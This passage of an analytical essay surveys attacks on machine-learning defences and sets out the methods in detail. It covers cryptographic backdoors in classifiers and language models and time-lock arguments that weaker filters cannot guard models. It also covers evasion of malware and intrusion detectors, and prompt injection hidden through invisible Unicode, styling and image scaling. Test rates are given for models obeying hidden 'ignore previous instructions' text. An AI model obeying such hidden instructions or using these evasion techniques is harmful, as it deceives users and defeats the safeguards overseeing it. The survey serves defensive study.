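Tramèr's attacker alters the input to somebody else's model, but an attacker who builds the model has more options. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* gives the example of a company that develops a machine-learning system for a client, plants a backdoor in it, and sells the key to the highest bidder. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular kind of input, the trigger, sets off.

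*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier by using digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging a signature without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of computation. A valid signature within the input triggers the backdoor. Without one, the classifier gives the same answers as the original classifier.

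A tester who can only send inputs and read the answers would need a valid signature to see any difference between the backdoored classifier and the original. Random tests will almost certainly miss the rare inputs that contain one, and finding one deliberately would amount to forgery. If secure signatures exist, no efficient test of this kind can tell the two classifiers apart. The signatures also make the backdoor non-replicable, meaning that a defender who has seen triggered inputs still can't make new ones.

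Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues say that a tester who can read the weights, however, might be able to detect this signature-based backdoor, because the check for a valid signature has to be somewhere in the network. They left open whether a natural training procedure could produce a backdoor that is both non-replicable and undetectable to such a tester.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes an attack that includes obfuscating the network, which in cryptography means rewriting a program so that it computes the same results but conceals how. The backdoor is then undetectable even to someone who inspects the network, who could otherwise see the secret key. A client might therefore avoid this particular attack by insisting on a network that hasn't been obfuscated. Backdoors that attackers train into a model with poisoned data come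 with no proof that they are undetectable, so only experiments can show how well they are hidden.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it and without access to the model's code or weights. The methods draw on random self-reducibility, a property that lets one work out the answer for a chosen input from the answers for random inputs.

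Linear functions are the simplest example of this property. Suppose the true answers follow a function $f$ with $f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b)$, and the defender wants the answer for an input $x$ that may contain a trigger. The defender picks a random $r$, asks the model about $x+r$ and $r$, and subtracts:

$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r).$$

If the arithmetic wraps around, as on a clock, $x+r$ is just as random as $r$, so neither query is likely to contain the trigger, even if $x$ does. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the subtraction gives a wrong answer at most 2% of the time. The defender can repeat it with new values of $r$ and take the most common result.

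The defence relies on a property of the true answers, which a dishonest supplier of the model cannot change. It therefore works only for problems whose answers have a suitable structure. No obvious equation of this kind describes whether an email is fraudulent, so the theorem does not yet offer a way to clean a mail filter or a language model.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Companies often put a small, fast filter in front of a large model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study whether such a filter can work without access to the model's internals. They later published a peer-reviewed version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

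The paper's main theorem applies to any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. For every such source, there exist a model and a source of adversarial prompts that can make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish these adversarial prompts from the innocent ones. Producing them takes about as long as producing innocent prompts, and the attacker and the model don't have to share a secret.

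The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that the sender can lock quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computation, even by dividing the work among many processors. The peer-reviewed version also assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and uses them to make a puzzle look random. The model has time to open a concealed puzzle and follow the instruction inside, but a faster filter does not have time to open the puzzle and cannot detect it.

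Malware that sleeps until a sandbox's analysis ends exploits a similar gap. But a sandbox can skip that delay by advancing its clock, whereas a filter can't skip the computation in a time-lock puzzle.

Whether the theorem applies to real filters depends partly on what "significantly faster" means. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the model a running time of $t$ and the filter $t^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, a model that takes a trillion steps has a filter that takes a million. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, a recent filter model, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the main models that companies deploy. This is evidence of a gap, but perhaps not the kind the theorem requires. If a filter always gets a tenth of the model's time, the ratio between their running times stays fixed, whereas with $t^{\varepsilon}$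 the ratio grows as $t$ grows. Opening a puzzle also requires performing steps in sequence, and a parameter count doesn't measure how many of these a model can perform.

The theorem proves only that some model exists for which filtering fails. In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct may be contrived, since it looks for a concealed puzzle, solves it and follows the instructions inside. In the later version, they argue that one such model is enough, because an outside body that imposes a filter can't see inside the models and needs a filter that works for all of them. This is a good argument against a regulator who wants to certify a single filter for every model, but a weaker one against a company that trained its own model and can examine how it behaves.

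The main theorem does not cover filters that run for as long as the model does, or models that would never solve a concealed puzzle. Some public accounts go further than the proof. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), Gluch describes the result as a resounding no to aligning language models externally, without understanding how they work inside. The article extends this conclusion to any filter-based system and any future technology.

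Ball and colleagues consider using a filter as powerful as the model. They ask how anyone would align such a filter, and why one wouldn't use it in place of the model. The second objection seems weaker, because a program that is good at recognising harmful requests may be bad at the work people want the model to do. They also prove a stronger theorem for the case in which the attacker and the model share a secret key. It covers every filter that runs in polynomial time, even one more powerful than the model, but an attack that relies on a shared key is closer to a backdoor than to an ordinary jailbreak.

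A filter on the model's output has more information, since it receives both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues prove that this filter can fail too, even if it runs for longer than the model. For this theorem, they construct the measure of harm along with the model, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates the proof in a different formalism, notes that this measure takes only the answer as input. The theorem therefore concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

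They conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, and that government auditors should have it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that external filters ignore a rich source of information inside the model. The theorem does not rule out the approach, but it does not show that it works, and the obfuscated backdoors suggest that it could fail if the developer is the attacker.

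Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a similar limit in existing models. Harmful output fell as they gave the filters more computation, then levelled off above zero. But they identified harmful output by keywords, so the plateau may partly reflect measurement errors.

### What more computing power would change

A perfect virus detector is impossible because the problem is undecidable, and faster computers would not change that. Defenders can avoid the problem by accepting some errors, blocking specified actions instead of predicting them, or allowing only programs that are certain to finish within a known time. Undecidability is the same obstacle for AI systems that write or run code as it is for malware.

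The guarantee for the signature-based backdoor is less absolute, because a tester with unlimited time would eventually find a valid signature. It also depends on unproved cryptographic assumptions, some of which new kinds of machine could undermine. Ball and colleagues note that quantum algorithms break most known time-lock puzzles, though perhaps not the newest ones. A defender may also get around the guarantee by reading the weights or, for suitable problems, by removing the backdoor without finding it.

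The gap in computing time between a filter and its model is partly the company's choice. If the company gave the filter as much time as the model, the main theorem of Ball and colleagues would no longer apply, but every request would cost more and take longer, even though most requests are harmless. Antivirus companies make a similar decision when they choose how long to run each file in a sandbox.

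## Experiments with small changes to images and malware files

Tramèr's theorem compares how hard it is to detect altered inputs with how hard it is to classify them. A defender also needs to know how much an attacker must change to get past a particular detector. Researchers have measured this many times, first on photographs and handwritten digits, and later on malware and network traffic.

### How a small change adds up

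Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, define an adversarial example as the original input plus the smallest change that alters the model's decision. If $O(x)$ is the decision about an input $x$, and $\|z\|$ is the size of a change $z$, the adversarial example is

$$x^* = x + \delta_x, \qquad \delta_x = \arg\min_{z}\,\{\|z\| : O(x+z) \neq O(x)\}.$$

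The size of a change can mean the number of values that change, the largest change to any one value, or the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs. In practice, an attack finds a small change without proving that it is the smallest.

Trial and error would be slow, because even a small photograph has thousands of values to vary. The gradient speeds up the search. When developers train a neural network, they compute a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse, and its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight. An attacker who has the model can compute the gradient for each value of the input instead. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, describe the best-known attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

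$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $y$ is the correct answer. The sign is $+1$ for each value that the attacker should increase to raise the loss, and $-1$ for each value to decrease. The attacker moves every value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction given by its sign.

A linear model shows why a tiny step can be enough. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100-by-100 grey image with brightness from 0 to 1, and the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.1. The attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Every one of these changes pushes the score the same way, so the total change is

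$$\sum_i |w_i| \times 0.01 = 10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 10.$$

No pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of the brightness range, but a change of 10 in the score could easily reverse the decision. Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less, because most of its effects cancel out. If every weight is either 0.1 or $-0.1$ and the attacker randomly brightens or darkens each pixel by the same amount, the score typically moves by about 0.1. Using the gradient changes the score about a hundred times as much.

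In a linear model the gradient is the same for every input, so one step is enough. In a neural network the gradient changes with the input, so stronger attacks take many small steps, recomputing it each time.

### Why researchers keep the change small

In image experiments, the limit on the size of a change is a proxy for whether a person would notice it, which a program can't easily judge. Nasr and colleagues give two reasons for the limit. First, people decide what an image shows, so if an attacker distorts a picture of a school bus until nobody can recognise it, the model is not wrong to call it something else. Second, people often look at the same image as the machine, so heavy distortion would reveal the attack.

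Changes to malware don't have to be small, because a file is malicious if it does harm when it runs, whatever it looks like, and hardly anyone reads its bytes. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker can change any number of bytes inside a comment in a web page without affecting what the visitor sees. Polymorphic viruses had already shown that two files can have almost no bytes in common and still do the same damage.

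A small change can also be worse for the attacker than a large one. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, warn that one misplaced byte will most likely corrupt an executable, while an attacker can safely add many bytes to the end of the same file. So the constraint for files is that the program must still run and do its harm. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless count changed bytes, because the count helps compare defences and show how fragile a model is. It doesn't measure how well the attack is hidden or how hard the attacker had to work.

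### A detector that adds up points

A hypothetical file detector scores each file on three features. The first is the program's imports, the list of operating-system functions it uses, and one forbidden import adds 3 points. High entropy, meaning that the bytes look random, adds 2 points because packing and encryption produce it. Each text string common in legitimate software subtracts 0.5 points. The detector blocks any file that scores 2 or more.

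A packed piece of malware with the forbidden import and no harmless strings scores 5. The attacker can't remove the import, because the malware needs that function. But the attacker can add strings that the program never uses. Six of them bring the score down to exactly 2, which is still too high, and the seventh brings it to 1.5:

$$3 + 2 - 7 \times 0.5 = 1.5.$$

The file now passes and runs as before. If the attacker left the program unpacked, the starting score would drop to 3 and three strings would be enough, but a signature might then match the exposed code.

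The defender could limit the credit for harmless strings to 1 point in total. No file with the forbidden import could then score below 2, so padding would stop working. However, the detector would also block every legitimate program that uses the same function.

Spam senders discovered this weakness long before anyone used it against neural networks. A statistical spam filter adds up evidence from the words in a message, so a sender can offset suspicious words by adding ones that are common in legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek studied this in 2005 as the "good word" attack. Demetrio and colleagues describe both this attack and its counterpart, in which the sender misspells typical spam words so the filter doesn't count them. The phishing emails padded with old newsletters and romance novels are recent good-word attacks.

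A spam message still has to persuade its reader, so the sender has to put the extra words where they won't distract, for instance in invisible text. Unused strings in a program don't have to be hidden this way.

### From numbers back to a working file

The made-up detector reduces each file to three numbers, and the attacker can easily produce a file whose numbers will pass. Real detectors may use thousands of features, and a set of numbers that would fool one may not correspond to any working file. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the feature space, which contains the numbers a model computes on, from the problem space, which contains the real objects an attacker has to produce.

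They identify four constraints on an attack in the problem space:

- The attacker can use only certain changes, such as adding code but not removing it.
- The altered object must keep its meaning or function, which for malware includes the harmful behaviour.
- It must look plausible to a person who examines it.
- The changes must survive any processing that comes before the model.

The last constraint would matter for the seven strings, because the score would go back to 5 if the defender first removed everything the program never uses. Pierazzi and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier attack on Android malware. The attack added entries to the file where an app declares its permissions, and a program that looks for unused permissions could remove them.

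Meeting these constraints can change other features too. Suppose the attacker adds a function call because the detector treats it as a good sign. The call needs valid arguments and perhaps a library, and these have features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features. If $x$ is the original set of features and $\delta^*$ is the change that the attacker wanted, the finished file has the features

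$$x + \delta^* + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the side effect. It can help or harm the attacker, who usually can't predict it without building the file.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working attack in the problem space requires a successful one in the feature space, within the limits that real objects impose. So if a defender can show that no permitted change to the features would fool the model, no real file will fool it either. A successful feature-space attack does not always guarantee a working real one, because the attacker may be unable to build the object. It does if the attacker can produce any permitted change to the features without side effects. Images nearly meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently, which helps explain why so many experiments use them.

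To show that attacks are possible despite these constraints, Pierazzi and colleagues built one against Android malware detectors, using a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Their program finds a feature that makes the detector more likely to classify an app as harmless. It then extracts the code for that feature, and everything that code needs to work, from a real harmless app and inserts it into the malware. The program only adds code, so the malicious part stays intact.

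The attack evaded both DREBIN, a well-known linear detector, and a hardened version of it that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. Pierazzi and colleagues generated thousands of apps, at an average of a few minutes each. They gave the attacker full knowledge of both detectors, so the result shows that a well-informed attacker can meet the constraints with reasonable effort, but not how well an outsider would do.

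### Ten detectors from 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, all designed to spot altered images. They used two standard collections of small images, CIFAR-10 (photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first doesn't know there is a detector and tries to fool only the classifier. The second knows everything about the detector and designs the attack to fool both the detector and the classifier, which is called an adaptive attack. The third knows how the defender trained the detector but doesn't have the finished detector or the exact training data.

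Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed. Against the second, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. The table shows four of the detectors. The percentages in the last column compare the average size of the change, measured as a straight-line distance, with the size needed without a detector.

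| How the detector works | Images | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier learns an extra category for altered images | Digits | Detects 98.5% | Always succeeds, with a change 10% larger |
| A second network examines the classifier's inner layers | Photographs | Detects 81%, with 28% false positives | Succeeds, with a change 34% larger that people still can't see |
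| A statistical test compares the image with training images of the same category | Digits | Detects the attack | Succeeds, with a change 86% larger that people begin to notice |
| The classifier answers repeatedly with random parts switched off, and disagreement raises an alarm | Photographs | Detects 95% | Succeeds, after a first attempt that failed |

Carlini and Wagner first attacked the last detector with the same approach that had beaten several others, but it still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced this to the formula their search was optimising, which suited this detector badly. Someone who had stopped there would have reported a fairly strong defence. The second detector in the table had looked strong for a similar reason, since it caught 99% of images from older, weaker attacks.

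Some detectors also relied on properties of the images rather than of the attacks. One used a statistical difference between original and altered MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner found that the pixels around the edge of an MNIST digit are almost always completely black, and typical attacks had changed them slightly. The difference disappeared in the photographs because they have no such border. In 80% of cases, the density test in the table rated the altered photograph as more typical of its category than the original.

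The third attacker was almost as successful as the second. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a defended model on each half, and attacked one to see whether the same images would fool the other. For the first detector in the table, 98% did. Because of this property, called transfer, an attacker may be able to develop an attack on a substitute model they trained themselves. The images needed larger changes, with an average distance of 5.3 compared with 2.26 when the attacker had the real model.

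These are old results on tiny images, and nobody would deploy those detectors now, but later work was slow to produce reliable ones. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, notes that in 2018 other researchers broke feature squeezing, which simplifies an image and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The advice it takes from Carlini and Wagner is still sound, particularly that researchers should test on more than MNIST and report false positives along with detections. Carlini and Wagner's practice of designing a new attack for each defence has also become the standard for testing the filters around language models.

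### Sending a file to the wrong scanner

Nasr and colleagues tested the detector that Gmail uses to look for malware in attachments. Running every scanner on every file would be too slow, so Gmail starts with a quick signature check. Other programs then identify the file's type and send it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. One of these programs is Magika, a neural network that Google had released publicly. At the time, the public copy had the same weights as the one in Gmail, so the researchers could compute its exact gradients.

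The attack targeted Magika rather than the malware scanners. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the PDF scanner may never examine it. For the attack to work, the victim's computer must still recognise the file as a PDF and open it. This is a parser differential like those that Ptacek and Newsham exploited, except that one of the two programs, Magika, is a neural network. The attacker finds the disagreement by calculation instead of by studying the file format.

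An attacker can't change a byte by 0.01, so the researchers adapted a method that two of them had helped develop for jailbreaking language models, whose input also consists of separate symbols. The gradient shows which bytes matter most. A program then tries replacements for them, keeps the one that misleads the model most, and repeats.

The test set contained 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. When the researchers ignored whether the files would still work, changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. They then tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, changing only bytes that the format leaves free, such as those in comments. The same success rate now took 13 bytes, so keeping the files working made the attack only slightly harder. These numbers are small partly because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, however long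 it is, and 13 bytes are nearly 1% of that.

Fooling Magika is only part of getting malware through Gmail. To test the full attack, the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect, altered it to fool Magika and the older file-type checks, and sent it to their own account. Gmail delivered it, but they first had to remove the ".pdf" ending from its name, because Gmail would otherwise have sent it to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's result. The file still opened correctly on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on some other systems the victim would have to restore the ending. The test shows that the full attack can work, but the researchers give no success rate for it, since the 90% figure applies to Magika alone.

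They then looked for a defence that would let Google keep publishing Magika. Retraining the private copy from a different random start helped against an attacker with one substitute model, who succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the exact model. But an attacker who trained many substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them did almost as well as one with the exact model. Secretly changing which parts of the file the model reads also failed, because an attacker who trained enough substitutes succeeded more than 90% of the time.

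Adversarial training, in which developers include altered files in the training data, had a different drawback. Training against 10-byte changes reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes reduced it to below 90%. For a service that handles billions of emails, even the smaller loss would affect many files.

The defence that worked best scrambles the selected bytes with a secret key before the private model reads a file, using a single round of the standard cipher AES. The developers train the model on scrambled bytes so it can still recognise file types, although further rounds of scrambling reduce its accuracy considerably. An attacker without the key can train substitute models with other keys, but file changes that fool these substitutes seldom work on the real model. With 512 substitutes and 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded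 only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

Compared with the other private models, which attackers could defeat using many substitutes, the scrambling is a large improvement. This is a fairer comparison than with the earlier attack, in which 13 bytes gave 90% success, because that attacker had the exact model. Some of the improvement over that result comes from no longer publishing the weights that Gmail uses. The scrambling doesn't help if someone steals the key and the model, and Nasr and colleagues accept that a persistent attacker could also search for weaknesses by sending many files to the real system. Anyone can do this with Gmail by opening two accounts, sending files from one to the other and seeing which arrive.

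### Attacks on network intrusion detectors

An outsider gets no such feedback from a network intrusion detector, the modern version of the monitors that Ptacek and Newsham tested, because its alarms go to the organisation's own security staff. This is one of the main arguments in another paper by elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, which reviews attacks published since 2022.

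Many of those attacks change the detector's features directly, which an attacker outside the network can't do. An attacker who changes the traffic itself has to guess which features the detector computes. Some of these depend on how the target's server responds, which the attacker doesn't control. Others are linked. For example, an attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening all the gaps between its packets. A careless change may also produce packets that the target discards, or break the attack they carry.

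The review finds three approaches that could work in practice, each with a serious weakness:

- The attacker adds random padding to packets without knowing anything about the detector. This is easy, but it can make the traffic more suspicious.
- The attacker infers the detector's decisions from signs such as response times and processor use. These signs are unreliable, and collecting them takes long enough that someone may notice.
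- The attacker trains a substitute and relies on transfer. In the published example, the attacker had half of the target's training data, which elShehaby and Matrawy consider unrealistic.

They also tested whether regular retraining hinders attackers. They trained three detectors on a public dataset of network traffic, updated them daily for three days, and attacked them with gradients from the first day. The attacker could change the features directly, which no real outsider could do. Before the attack, the neural network caught essentially all of the malicious traffic. The single-step method reduced this to 51% on the first day. A day later, the retrained network caught 88% when attacked with the same outdated gradients. For the linear detector, the rate fell from 100% to zero and then returned to 100%.

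This is a real obstacle for an attacker who needs several days to prepare, but it does not make the detector safe. The neural network, which missed almost no malicious traffic before the attack, still missed 12% of it a day later. The attacker in this experiment also did not look for changes that would survive retraining. Nasr and colleagues did, by training many substitutes, and retraining alone then gave little protection. The experiments differ, since the network detectors also received new data each day, but an adaptive attacker would probably have done better than the one elShehaby and Matrawy simulated.

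Their study of architecture, also the source of the single-step formula, raises a similar doubt. It tested about 2,200 versions of a neural-network detector and found that those with fewer layers and a moderate number of features were generally harder to fool. In the linear example, a step of 0.01 changes the score by 10 with 10,000 inputs but by only 0.03 with 30, which suggests why the number of features matters. The best simple design also did better than deeper networks with adversarial training.

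However, elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of this to gradient masking, in which the network's gradient is zero in many places and gives the attack little information about how to change the input. Inputs that fool the network may still exist, and an attacker could look for them with a different formula, as Carlini and Wagner did, or on a substitute model with more useful gradients. The study used only three standard attacks, so its results don't show whether a detector is hard to fool or whether the inputs that fool it are just hard to find with those attacks.

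elShehaby and Matrawy therefore call these attacks "impractical" in their review's title mainly because of the access an attacker needs. Their own experiment shows that a detector can fail badly when the attacker has its gradients. Their conclusion is most convincing for a private detector whose decisions attackers cannot see. It does not extend to Gmail, where the attacker had a public copy of the model and could see which messages arrived.

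### What is old and what is new

Attackers can pad malware with harmless content in almost the same way that spammers pad email. Demetrio and colleagues describe a good-word attack on Windows malware detectors that inserts pieces of legitimate programs into malware. It works because a trained detector weighs signs that a file is harmless against signs that it is malicious. Signature matching only checks for specific bytes, so adding harmless content to a known virus doesn't prevent a match as long as those bytes are still there.

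Attackers have also long tested malware against a copy of the defense. A malware writer can buy an antivirus program and keep altering a file until the program no longer detects it. The public copy of Magika gave attackers the same opportunity. The obvious response in both cases is to keep attackers from getting a copy. This works better against malware writers, because testing against another company's product helps them little if the two products use different signatures.

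Trained models give the attacker two advantages that antivirus programs did not. The first is the gradient, which shows which parts of an input to change and in which direction, whereas an antivirus program reports only whether a file passed. Attackers don't always need the gradient, since Nasr and colleagues point out that they could try random changes and keep the best ones. Only evidence from outside the laboratory can show whether real attackers compute gradients at all.

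The second is transfer, which works because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. The attacker's copy therefore doesn't have to be the same product. Demetrio and colleagues report that malware they altered to fool their own models also got past some well-known commercial products. A company that keeps its detector secret is still exposed to transfer unless it also makes the detector hard to imitate, as Google did with the secret key.

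## Experiments on hiding text and images from people

People read emails, CVs and web pages, sometimes the same ones they give to a model, but hardly anyone reads the bytes of a program. An attacker who plants an instruction in such a document therefore has to hide it from human readers. Researchers have measured in some detail how models respond to hidden text, but they know much less about what people notice.

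### What the person sees and what the model receives

A file stores a document as a sequence of codes, and a program has to render them, or draw them on a screen, before a person can read the document. A language model usually receives the codes themselves, or text that another program has extracted from the file, so the person and the model can get different texts.

Styling is the simplest way to exploit this, as with the zero font size in Gibney's email. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes many other styles that work in web pages and PDFs. Text can match the colour of its background, be fully transparent, lie underneath an image or sit outside the visible page. An author can also put text in a PDF layer and switch that layer off so that it doesn't appear. Murray notes that a common text-extraction program skips such layers, but ChatGPT could still read them. A defender therefore can't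 assume that the model receives the same text that one program extracts.

A document can also carry its own font, which assigns a drawing to each character code. If the attacker assigns the wrong drawings, the reader sees a different sentence from the one in the file.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character in the world's writing systems, includes invisible characters for tasks such as controlling how neighbouring letters join. Because these characters are part of the text, they usually remain when someone pastes a passage as plain text, which removes styling.

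Look-alike characters hide a difference between characters rather than a message. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same to a reader but have different codes, so a tokeniser can distinguish them.

An attacker can hide an instruction in metadata without disguising it, because most viewers show metadata only on request. Documents have fields for a title, an author or keywords, and images can have written descriptions for blind readers. The instruction reaches the model only if the extraction program includes the field containing it in the prompt.

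Attackers can also make a model receive a different image from the one a person sees. Many models accept pictures only up to a certain size, so software shrinks larger ones first. Suppose a program reduces a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100 by keeping one pixel from each block of 10 by 10. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can set those 10,000 to form a different picture, such as a written instruction. The other 990,000 stay the same, so a person sees the original picture with perhaps a faint speckle, while the model receives only the attacker's pixels.

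Whether this works depends on how the program shrinks the picture. Each new pixel $y$ is a weighted average of the 100 pixels $x_i$ in its block:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{100} w_i x_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{100} w_i = 1.$$

Keeping a single pixel means giving it a weight of 1 and the rest 0. If all the weights are 0.01, turning one pixel from black to white changes $y$ by only a hundredth of the brightness range. The attacker would then have to alter most of the block, and a person would probably notice. Many programs use methods between these two extremes. Developers can defend against the attack by averaging over the whole block or showing the user the reduced picture.

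Image-scaling attacks differ from the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner studied because the model correctly interprets the picture it receives, which the user never saw. The attacker needs to know about the resizing software but not the model's gradients.

### Text that people can read but models misjudge

Attackers can use invisible and look-alike characters to corrupt a message so that a model misjudges it while people read it normally, or to send the model a message that people can't see. The first use is closer to spam, and researchers studied it earlier.

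*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic study of this whole family of alterations. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) had covered look-alikes, and *Fall of Giants* (2021) had covered invisible characters two months before *Bad Characters*. *Bad Characters* compared both with two other kinds of alteration. One uses the control characters that let Arabic or Hebrew appear within English text, which can make a program display letters in a different order from the one in the file. The other adds a letter followed by a backspace, so the letter disappears from the screen but not from the file.

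The researchers tested eight models, three of them commercial, on five tasks: translation, detecting abusive comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding names, and labelling emotions. The attacker could query a model but not see its weights. A search program placed up to five alterations in a text at random, kept the placements that did the most damage, combined them and tried again. The search took about seven minutes per sentence for one translation model and 18 seconds per comment for an abusive-language detector.

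In one example, the reader sees a request to send money to account 1234, but the French translation gives the account as 4321 because the file contains the digits in reverse order. In another, the detector's estimate of the probability that an abusive sentence was toxic fell from 96.8% to 8.2%.

The attacks also worked when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer. In the task of relating two sentences, which has three possible labels, the attacker got the chosen label up to 80.0% of the time with five alterations. Without any alteration, the rate would be about 33%, since one of the three labels is already correct. Attackers who saw only the model's final label, without its probabilities, did almost as well, succeeding 79.6% of the time. The best result for finding names was 90.2%, but by a lenient measure that required only one token to receive the attacker's label, which could happen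 in some sentences without an attack.

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, including IBM's abuse detector. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the tokenisers discard these characters or that the models learned to handle them in training. Look-alikes, reordering and deletions still worked on all three models, so removing only invisible characters would not stop most of these attacks.

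These models are far smaller and older than current assistants, so the success rates are a poor guide to today's systems. Differences between displayed and stored text affect other software too. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same visible query with 250 invisible characters returned none. *Boosting Big Brother*, by Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, later showed that such alterations can manipulate Google and Bing results.

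An alteration is useful only if it reaches its target. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible and look-alike characters survived in text messages, and that the altered messages looked identical to the originals on Android and iOS phones. Deletions are harder to deliver because most programs don't include the deleted letters when someone copies the text.

Boucher and colleagues also tested a defence against all four kinds. Their program draws the text as an image, reads it back with optical character recognition (OCR), and gives only the result to the model. In the translation experiment, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used look-alike characters. The defence also lowered the quality score for ordinary translations by 6.2%, because OCR sometimes misreads clean text.

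### Text that models can read but people can't

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested the second use of invisible characters. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people can solve and machines can't, and this experiment reverses that. Each of 30 trivia questions contained an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer. Graves counted the model as complying only if its output contained the hidden answer and not the correct one.

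The experiment used two encodings. The first represents each letter as a sequence of eight invisible characters, with one character standing for 0 and another for 1. The second uses Unicode Tags, an obsolete set of invisible characters with a counterpart for each English letter, so each hidden letter takes only one character.

Graves also varied how much the system prompt revealed. The first version gave no hint, the second named the invisible characters and mentioned that they encoded an instruction, and the third gave complete decoding rules. A fourth condition kept those rules but changed the hidden instruction from a plain request to one that told the model to ignore all previous instructions. Graves tested each model with and without a tool for running Python code, collecting 8,308 outputs in total.

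The table shows how often each model complied, averaged over both encodings and all four levels.

| Model | Without the Python tool | With the Python tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool matters because it lets a model decode the text with a few lines of Python. Without it, the model has to work out the letters from a long run of unfamiliar tokens.

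The hints had a large effect that these averages don't show. With neither a hint nor the tool, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, compliance ranged from 0 to 11%, depending on the model and encoding. With both the tool and hints, it reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations.

The more effective encoding also differed by company. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of instructions in the first encoding but almost none in Unicode Tags. Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in Tags and 48 to 68% in the first encoding. Graves suspects that the companies' tokenisers handle the characters differently but did not test this. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read a document could include both encodings.

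Some models complied less when the hidden text included a command to ignore previous instructions. Sonnet seemed to comply more, at 59.6% compared with 43.7% for plain requests. But runs with this command always included full decoding rules, while some plain-request runs included only partial hints or none, so the hints may explain Sonnet's increase. The declines for Opus and GPT-5.2 are more convincing because they occurred despite the extra help.

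The high rates mostly measure what a model can decode when told how. An outsider who can only send an email or publish a web page has no access to the system prompt. An attacker who could put decoding rules there could often put the harmful instruction there too, although the rules might look more innocent to a reviewer. The runs without hints are the relevant ones for outsiders, and they suggest that invisible text seldom works.

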